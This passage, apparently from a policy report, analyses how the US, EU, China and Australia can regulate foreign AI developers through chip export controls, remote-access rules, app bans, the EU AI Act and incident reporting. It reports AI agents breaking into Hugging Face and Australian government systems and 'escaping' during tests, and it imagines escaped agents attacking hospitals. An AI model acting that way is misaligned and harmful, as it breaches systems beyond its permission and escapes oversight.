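The United States may never collect a fine from Larch, the invented developer in Shenzhen, but it can give orders to companies that Larch depends on. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Larch sells its app through American app stores. If the government orders Nvidia not to supply Larch, it can enforce the order without a Chinese court because Nvidia is in California.

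### Licences to buy chips

A seller needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send the most advanced AI chips to China. This applies even to chips made in Taiwan, as most of Nvidia's are, because US export law covers certain foreign goods made with American technology. Without these chips, Larch has to train its models on slower ones.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It had normally refused licences for these sales, but *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials decide case by case. The seller must certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent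 American laboratory must test the chips before export, but the policy doesn't require testing of the models the buyer trains on them.

By 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

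Larch can turn to Chinese chips, particularly Huawei's Ascend processors. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the bureau warned in May 2025 that using them "risks violating" US export rules. The bureau can do little to stop a company in Shenzhen, however, and supply is a bigger obstacle. Consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.) He calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

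### The rule on renting chips abroad

Larch can rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia instead of owning them, and send its training data there over the internet. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

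On 16 November 2026 Commerce released an interim rule against this practice, and it took effect three days later. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other restricted countries, such as Russia and Iran. If the data centre won't disclose enough about its customers, the department presumes the seller knows.

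The rule also binds data centre operators. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it covers anyone who possesses the chips, even an operator that had no part in importing them. Operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the bureau will decide case by case. A Malaysian operator might not fear an American fine, but it will have a reason to comply because it will want to buy the next generation of chips.

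The threshold is low enough to cover clusters much too small to train a frontier model in a useful time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed it. At 40% of their top speed, which is realistic for a large training run, those chips would take about four months to do the 3.3 × 10^24 operations behind DeepSeek's V3 and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Commerce's earlier decisions. If most of the 880,000 chips it had approved by May were H200s, they would have been enough for more than a thousand clusters of this size inside China.

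Larch could try renting slightly less than the limit from each of several data centres. This wouldn't help much with a single large training run, because its chips have to exchange data constantly and the rule counts linked sites that share work toward a single limit. Unconnected sites would still be useful for smaller experiments. Larch could also rent through a company that hides its ownership, although the rule also covers indirect access.

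Foreign developers can avoid the rule more simply by renting data-centre capacity in Virginia, since it applies only to data centres abroad. This gap has an advantage for American officials, who can question the operator of a data centre in Virginia, inspect its records and take it to court much more easily than an operator in Malaysia.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge, because it departs from the bureau's earlier advice that remote use of computing falls outside its export rules. The bureau supported the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but hasn't become law, and WilmerHale doubts that the bureau already has the power to impose every part of the rule. The bureau also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably argue that it had no warning.

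Reuters reported on 26 November that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late, and one source thought the restrictions could push it into 2027. The rule was then a week old, so it can't explain the whole delay. According to VOA, someone familiar with Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

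### Megaspeed and the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled US technology, and the Commerce Department usually refuses to grant one. Suppliers bear the legal duty and must check the list before they sell. A listed company can try to buy through an unlisted one, so intermediaries matter as much as developers.

On 23 November Commerce listed one such intermediary, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and a major Nvidia customer, together with six other companies in Southeast Asia, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, as Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. Alibaba and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing.

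US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put it on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its own list until 17 months later, after a political scandal over Nvidia's links to the company. The department had not added anyone to that list since October 2025.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department left out a footnote, used in earlier cases of this kind, that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. The department replies that supplying Megaspeed with advanced AI chips is now illegal wherever the chips are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* supports the department on advanced chips,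 because a separate rule already covers them worldwide, but the omission could still matter for lower-performance chips.

Being on Commerce's list doesn't stop a developer from releasing new models. Commerce listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping China's military modernise. In June 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which US government evaluators judged "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Commerce has held off listing DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

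A listing also does not ban a developer's models, although *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes listing Chinese laboratories as an option that would block American access to their technology. The list restricts what people supply to a company, and an American who downloads its published weights isn't supplying anything. However, sending the developer unpublished technical data to fix a problem could need a licence.

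### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 4 December the congressional leaders and committee chairs whose approval was needed had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. They had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the chip provisions have a good chance of becoming law.

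The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. Lau and colleagues described a revised version in November as a permanent ban, but Eastland later reported that the ban would last at least 18 months. Congress could also settle much of the doubt about Commerce's November rule by restricting remote access in statute.

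The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require chips sent abroad to carry a location tracker or another way to detect diversion. Nvidia and others had argued that tracking might not be feasible. But days before Eastland's report, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that can locate its chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking machines after a period of negotiation with allies. That would make it harder for China to replace the chips it can't buy, but the effect would take years.

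### Keeping a product out of the American market

Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can block transactions in information technology from countries that the government calls foreign adversaries, including China and Russia. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Kaspersky also had to stop sending updates to Americans, but existing customers could legally keep using the software.

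A similar order could stop Larch from selling its app in the United States. The company would probably challenge it, because the emergency powers law behind the executive order doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to stop President Trump's first ban on TikTok. Larch could argue that the exemption also covers a chatbot's answers, or even a file of model weights. No court appears to have decided whether it does.

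Congress avoided the problem in its 2024 law on TikTok by regulating app stores and hosting companies directly. A store that carries a banned app can owe $5,000 for each American user. If Larch's app had two million American users, the store could owe $10 billion, compared with perhaps $50 million a year in commission on Larch's sales. But the law applies only to apps that let users share content with one another, so Congress would probably have to amend it to cover an ordinary chatbot. The penalty also deters stores only if they expect the government to enforce it. Apple and Google removed TikTok in January 2025 and restored it in February, after the Justice Department assured them that they wouldn't be penalised.

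Removing Larch's app would reduce its sales, but Americans could still visit its website, and cheaper access through a browser might recover some of the lost sales.

Bans on government use are easier to pass. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. A Chinese developer loses very little business from such bans because it had almost no US government customers. Governments also impose them mainly because they fear spying, so a developer that starts testing its models for weapons risks can't expect a ban to be lifted in return.

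A ban on named models can miss products built from them. Composer 2, a model offered by the coding tool Cursor, is based on a version of Moonshot's Kimi, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. An agency that blocked "Kimi" might still buy Composer 2. NDTV also reports that officials are considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Buyers could then find out more easily which models they are using, but not whether those models are safe.

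### Duties on American clouds

Many businesses use open-weight models hosted by a cloud company. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to look more closely at the hosting of Chinese open-weight models, but no published bill appears to set safety duties for the hosts. Congress could require large cloud companies to have a model tested for dangerous capabilities before offering it to customers, and to add a filter if the model failed. If Hazel, the invented laboratory in Berlin, published a risky model, the duty would fall on hosts such as Amazon and Microsoft.

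Hazel would lose its easiest route to American businesses. A determined customer could still rent bare servers, download Hazel's weights and run them there. The cloud company normally can't see what a customer runs on them, and many banks and hospitals wouldn't want it to. A duty on model catalogues would therefore make ordinary use safer without stopping a skilled criminal. Congress could apply the duty to every open-weight model, American or foreign, which would make it easier to defend as a safety rule.

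| Lever | Who must obey | Larch in Shenzhen | Hazel in Berlin | Willow, somewhere in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Chip sellers | Can't easily buy the best chips | Can buy them freely | Depends on the country |
| Rule on rented chips | Chip sellers and foreign data centres | Loses large clusters abroad | Little effect | Little effect outside the restricted countries |
| Entity List | Suppliers of US technology | Loses supplies if listed | Loses supplies if listed | Loses supplies if listed |
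| Power over foreign technology | Sellers and distributors | Could lose its American sales | Doesn't apply, because Germany isn't an adversary | Has no American sales |
| App store ban | App stores | Loses most of its sales | Has no app | Has no American app |
| Duties on clouds | Cloud companies | Little effect, because it runs its own service | Loses its easiest route to businesses | No effect |

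Most of these levers work best on Larch because it is Chinese, regardless of how carefully it tests its models. They would have much less effect on a reckless developer in Germany.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Once Hazel publishes its weights, everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy that runs without Hazel's servers, so Hazel can't switch it off. If 50,000 people download the model in the first week and 99% of them obey a request to delete it, 500 people still have it, and any of them can upload it again. Others will already have fine-tuned and renamed it. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and are the basis of about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review.

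Export law doesn't help much either. Even the Biden administration's strictest rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, controlled only the weights of certain advanced closed models. The bureau stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Removing a model from the main hosting sites still reduces its use, particularly if the model is very large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would need eight H200 chips to fit in memory. Few people own a machine like that, so most would use the model through a host that the government can reach. But someone planning a serious attack could rent such a machine for a few hundred dollars a day.

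Congress could also make it illegal to download or run a named model. Law-abiding companies would comply, and the developer would lose influence and some paid support work, but the people most likely to misuse the model would be the least likely to obey. The government has much more influence over the developer before the model is published, when the developer still needs chips to finish training.

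China's government may restrict the publication of model weights. On 16 October it proposed adding AI technologies to its export control list and required exporters to register certain transfers in the meantime, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is not yet clear whether posting weights online would count as an export.

### Would binding American companies hand the lead to foreign ones?

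Opponents of regulation argue that if American developers must stop to test their models while Chinese developers don't, the less careful Chinese developers will take the lead. How serious this risk is depends partly on how far behind they are now.

In May 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, National Law Review reports. The same month, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. The gap in coding may therefore be shorter than six months, though a leaderboard for one skill is weaker evidence than a broad evaluation. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, these figures also roughly indicate how far open-weight models trail closed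 ones.

Suppose the US lead is six months and a new law requires two months of testing before each release. Developers can train their next model while they test the current one, so the lead in released models falls to four months and stays there. If the law also slowed American research by 10%, the lead would shrink by another month every ten months and disappear after 40 months. So the US could keep a lead under a fixed testing period, but could eventually lose it under a rule that slows research. The state laws neither set a testing period nor slow research, since they don't require a developer to wait before releasing a model.

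This calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep up their pace, but they partly depend on American technology. Some train on American chips, and American companies accuse several of distilling their models. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. Anthropic has added safeguards against the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such measures could soon affect smaller updates, while limits on rented computing would do more to hold back flagship models. He expects the gap to widen in the near term, but he also thinks the move to Chinese chips could make the industry less vulnerable to US restrictions. Chip restrictions may therefore become less effective the more the government uses them.

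Restricting access to American customers is a weaker option. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a platform that connects customers to many models, but this figure doesn't represent the whole market. A business that runs Moonshot's Kimi on its own servers may pay Moonshot nothing, so Moonshot loses little if the business has to stop.

The objection is partly right, because a domestic rule can delay the danger but not remove it. If American developers withhold a dangerous ability, a Chinese open-weight model may offer it six to eight months later, and its users can remove any filter. The delay is valuable because it leaves time to fix software or prepare medical defences, but the remaining danger is a reason to seek better conduct from foreign developers as well.

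### Offering chips in return for safety

Chip controls can slow Larch down, but they give it no reason to test its models more carefully if doing so won't ease the controls. Zhipu signed the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024 and was added to the Entity List eight months later. The listing was about military links, so keeping the commitments wouldn't have got Zhipu removed from the list.

Suppose access to American computing is worth $400 million a year to Larch, and a proper safety programme would cost $60 million. Larch has a financial reason to adopt the programme only if doing so raises its chance of getting access by more than 15 percentage points.

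| How Commerce decides | Chance of access with the programme | Chance without it | Expected gain from the programme | Worth $60m to Larch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all Chinese developers | 0% | 0% | $0 | No |
| Ignores safety | 40% | 40% | $0 | No |
| Considers safety, but politics usually decides | 20% | 10% | $40m | No |
| Publishes a safety standard and usually honours it | 70% | 10% | $240m | Yes |

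The Validated End User (VEU) programme for data centres is a partial precedent. Under CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a foreign data centre could qualify for easier access to chips by meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards. The November rule ended the programme, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The programme protected chips from theft and misuse, but a similar scheme could set standards for the models trained on those chips.

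Commerce would first have to publish the standard. It could require tests for cyber and biological weapons risks, protection of the weights, and incident reports within 72 hours. A developer would also have to agree not to publish the weights of a model that failed the tests, because nobody could undo the release.

Both sides would then need to trust the evaluator. Larch wouldn't let American officials examine its weights, and Commerce wouldn't rely on a laboratory that Larch had chosen. Evaluators in a third country could test the model through a restricted connection without receiving a copy, though China might have to approve that arrangement too.

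Rented computing would be a better reward for meeting a safety standard than chips. The United States can't take chips back once Nvidia has shipped them to China, but a data centre can cut off a customer that stops complying. Commerce could try this by making a safety standard a condition of the licences that data centres need by February. An outright ban in the defence bill would leave Commerce with less to offer unless Congress included an exception.

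The strongest argument against such a deal is that it would give a rival more computing power. Larch could pass every safety test and still use what it learned to build military systems, and Commerce would struggle to detect this. Few members of Congress would vote to take that risk in December 2026, and their caution is reasonable.

The idea is more promising for developers in countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries. Exporters already need a licence to ship advanced chips to most of the Middle East. If Birch, the American holdout, moved its training to Dubai to escape American safety rules, its chips would probably need an export licence from Commerce. Commerce could refuse the licence unless Birch accepted the tests and audits it had moved to avoid.

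## When another government's rules cover the company

US law has very little power over Hazel, the invented laboratory in Berlin, but European law has much more. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based and even if the model is free. Under guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, publishing a model's weights for download counts as putting it on the market. The Act therefore covers Hazel, as well as Larch in Shenzhen and Alder in the United States if they have European customers.

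### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm, must also test the models (partly by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that these duties apply to open-source models too.

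The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and it has no revenue test. The Commission can designate a model trained with less computation if its abilities are comparable, and can raise or lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act provides neither power. The table shows how the two approaches treat some of the invented companies, assuming that all except Rowan offer their models in Europe.

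| Company | US state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, which has a very large model and almost no revenue | Lighter duties only | Full safety duties |
| Hawthorn, which trained its model with 9 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Full safety duties |
| Elm, which fine-tuned another company's model | Probably not covered in California and New York, unclear in Illinois | Probably not covered, because it added only about 0.3% to the original computing |
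| Rowan, whose model only its own staff use | Full duties | Probably not covered, unless its European products depend on the model |
| Hazel, which publishes its weights | Probably covered, but very hard to enforce | Full safety duties |

The most important difference between the AI Act and the state laws is in how they cover Hazel. Nobody can recall published weights, so a duty to test the model and reduce its risks before publication is far more useful than a fine afterwards. Rowan is the only company that the state laws cover better than the AI Act does, because the Act mostly applies to models on the market.

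The European duty to reduce risk is also stricter than a duty to follow one's own plan. Birch, the American holdout, could satisfy SB 53 by following its weak plan, but in Europe the Commission could object that Birch hadn't properly assessed the risk and order it to do more.

### Signing the Code of Practice or refusing

The Act states its safety duties in a few general sentences. Independent experts filled in the details in a Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of systemic-risk models, who promise to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release, and normally use independent evaluators. They also agree to report incidents within deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical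 infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The AI Office sees much more of this material than the public does, whereas the American state laws rely heavily on publication.

The Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code. A company that signs can comply by a method the Commission has already accepted. The Commission mainly checks whether the company keeps to the Code, and must take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that refuses to sign has to prove that it meets the same legal duties by other adequate means. In its guidance, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the Code, and warns it to expect more questions and requests for access.

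The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. That left Meta to persuade the Commission that its own safety framework was just as good. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most for catastrophic risk, and called the copyright rules overreach. Companies can sign at any time, so these positions may have changed.

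Meta's complaint should be taken seriously, because the Code may be becoming compulsory in practice. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with "its three chapters another way". If a measure in the Code goes beyond the Act, a company should be able to refuse it and defend that refusal in the EU's courts. But a regulator needs some standard for judging a company that refuses, and a published one that most competitors have accepted is fairer than one it makes up during the investigation.

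### Reaching a developer outside Europe

Before a foreign developer puts a general-purpose model on the European market, it must appoint a representative in the EU. Open-source developers don't need one unless their models present systemic risk. The representative checks that the developer has prepared its technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the office why. Senator Blackburn's draft would require an American agent to do little more than accept court papers.

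The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the limit is 3% for companies with turnover above €500 million.

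For Alder, with $36.5 billion in revenue, the maximum European penalty would be about $1.1 billion, compared with $2 million under SB 53 in the earlier example. Even a quarter of the European maximum would exceed the $225 million needed to deter Alder in that example.

The Commission would find it as hard to collect the money from a company with no European assets as France did with Clearview. American developers with many European subscribers have far more to lose. They usually train one model for the whole world, so tests they run to satisfy the Commission can protect Americans too.

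That benefit disappears if a company avoids Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. A company could also release a model in America, say, three months before Europe, so Americans would be using it before the European duties fully applied. Companies can vary filters by country even more easily than release dates.

### The Commission's first cases

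In late August the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers about safety, security and outside evaluation. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

Chinese companies were among those that received requests, according to Arab48, but the Commission didn't name them. Arab48 says the replies from more than 30 companies were about safety, while Mondaq says the requests to that many companies were about training data and copyright. If Mondaq is right, the inquiry may reveal little about how Chinese developers handle catastrophic risk.

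No Chinese company was on the Code's original list of signatories in August 2025, but that doesn't show that any of them broke the law. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a third of the computing at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Because V3 was on the market before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet even the basic duties for it. Newer and larger Chinese models could well exceed the threshold, and the Commission can demand the training figures that California would struggle to get.

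The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are harder cases. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

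The official's reading makes practical sense, because an attack harms its victim just as much if it began in a laboratory. But the Act's duties depend on a developer putting a model on the market, and an escape doesn't amount to that. The Commission would have a stronger case if it asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell models in Europe and signed the Code, had assessed their risks properly. The exemption also ends when a model goes on sale, so it wouldn't cover a careless test of a model that Europeans were already using.

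On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which limits what a reporting duty can reveal.

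Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Any fine could be years away. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and that each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The model involved would be obsolete by then, so the power to restrict a model is likely to matter more than the fine.

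The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament have signed an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing and test results. They also want the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to removing a model from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission may hesitate because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

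### What China asks of its own developers

China controls the launch of public AI services more tightly than the United States does, but mainly for other reasons. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The supporting technical requirements, issued in 2024, list 31 risks, most of them about what the chatbot says, such as political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could probably pass the assessment while giving a trained biologist dangerous help.

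The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and products that a company doesn't offer there. If Larch sold its app only to Americans, it wouldn't need to go through this process.

Chinese officials take catastrophic risks seriously in their guidance. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed industry commitments to set up safety teams, test their models and protect them from attack. These commitments resemble the 2023 White House pledge and are just as hard to enforce. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks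 but does not set a test that a frontier model must pass.

China could close part of this gap faster than the United States could. Its regulators already review public chatbots before launch, so they could add tests for weapons risks to that review. They would still need a separate rule for models that a company publishes or sells only abroad.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It also reached three other government systems. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, when it emailed a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable, though minor in one respect, because there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details.

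Australia had strong grounds to complain about OpenAI's breach but no obvious law to use. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach was illegal. The federal police didn't investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics. OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting and conceded that disclosure was currently voluntary, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

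On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review, without publishing its findings or the full report. He plans a bill in 2027 and a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists the duties under consideration, which include security controls, published safety frameworks, independent evaluation and rapid incident reports. These standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia.

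A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay but not removed it. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of finding the breach, Australia would have known at least two weeks earlier, in August or at the very start of September, but still not in June or July. To shorten the delay before the breach was found, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in, and government agencies to monitor their own systems.

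The review also asked officials to consider a new crime for a company whose model causes harm after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the company intended the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. A company whose employee pays a bribe for its benefit is guilty unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Putting the same burden on AI developers would help, because prosecutors in Canberra would otherwise need records that OpenAI keeps in California to prove that its precautions were unreasonable.

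AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks fines can't deter companies this rich and wants the people who run them to be criminally liable. The proposed offence, as described so far, would apply to the company rather than the people who run it. Australia would also have trouble collecting a fine from a developer with no business there, but OpenAI has Australian customers, which gives the government some leverage.

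### What governments could agree

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to tell the US Commerce Department about the Medicare breach, but nobody would have had to tell Australia. Governments could fix this by agreeing to pass on any report that involves another country's systems. Each government would need a domestic reporting law first, since it can't pass on what its own companies haven't disclosed.

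Nuclear power offers a precedent. Swedish technicians detected radiation from the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 before the Soviet Union admitted anything. Just five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring them to notify countries that an accident might affect. The convention has no penalty for failing to notify, but neighbouring countries can detect radiation fairly easily, so a country that hides an accident will probably be found out. A break-in by an AI agent can look like the work of an ordinary criminal, so a government might think it could get away with not reporting it.

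Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel of this sort, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. Before a November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

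The channel could be very useful in an emergency. Suppose Larch's agents escape during a test and start attacking hospitals in Ohio. If Beijing quickly explained that this was an accident and sent technical details, American officials could block the agents sooner and would be less likely to mistake the attack for a military operation. But neither part of the agreement would replace a law in either country. The channel places no duty on Larch, and exchanging test methods doesn't require either country to use them. Each side will also withhold methods that reveal what its own models can do.

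A broader agreement would take longer. Uuk describes a renewed European push for a global pact, which Virkkunen is pursuing through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk also describes a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board. Both could produce common definitions even without a treaty. These would save a company from having to work out during an attack whether California, New York, the EU and Australia all count it as an incident, which would take time its engineers need.

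Mutual recognition of audits, where each government accepts inspections approved by the other, would also save work. The United States and the EU already do this for many medicine factories, after spending years checking that each other's inspectors were good enough. The obstacle for frontier AI is that the inspections would check different things. An Illinois auditor will check whether Alder followed its own framework, while the Commission checks whether Alder adequately reduced the risk. Birch could therefore pass the Illinois audit and still break European law.

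Governments could start by accepting the same test results without having to accept each other's conclusions. If an approved evaluator found that Alder's filter blocked 97% of weapons requests, the Commission, Illinois and Australia could all use that figure and decide separately whether it was good enough. They would have to agree on who could act as an evaluator, what access the evaluator needed, and who could see the full results. Alder would undergo one set of tests instead of three, and the few people qualified to run them would have time to test Birch as well.
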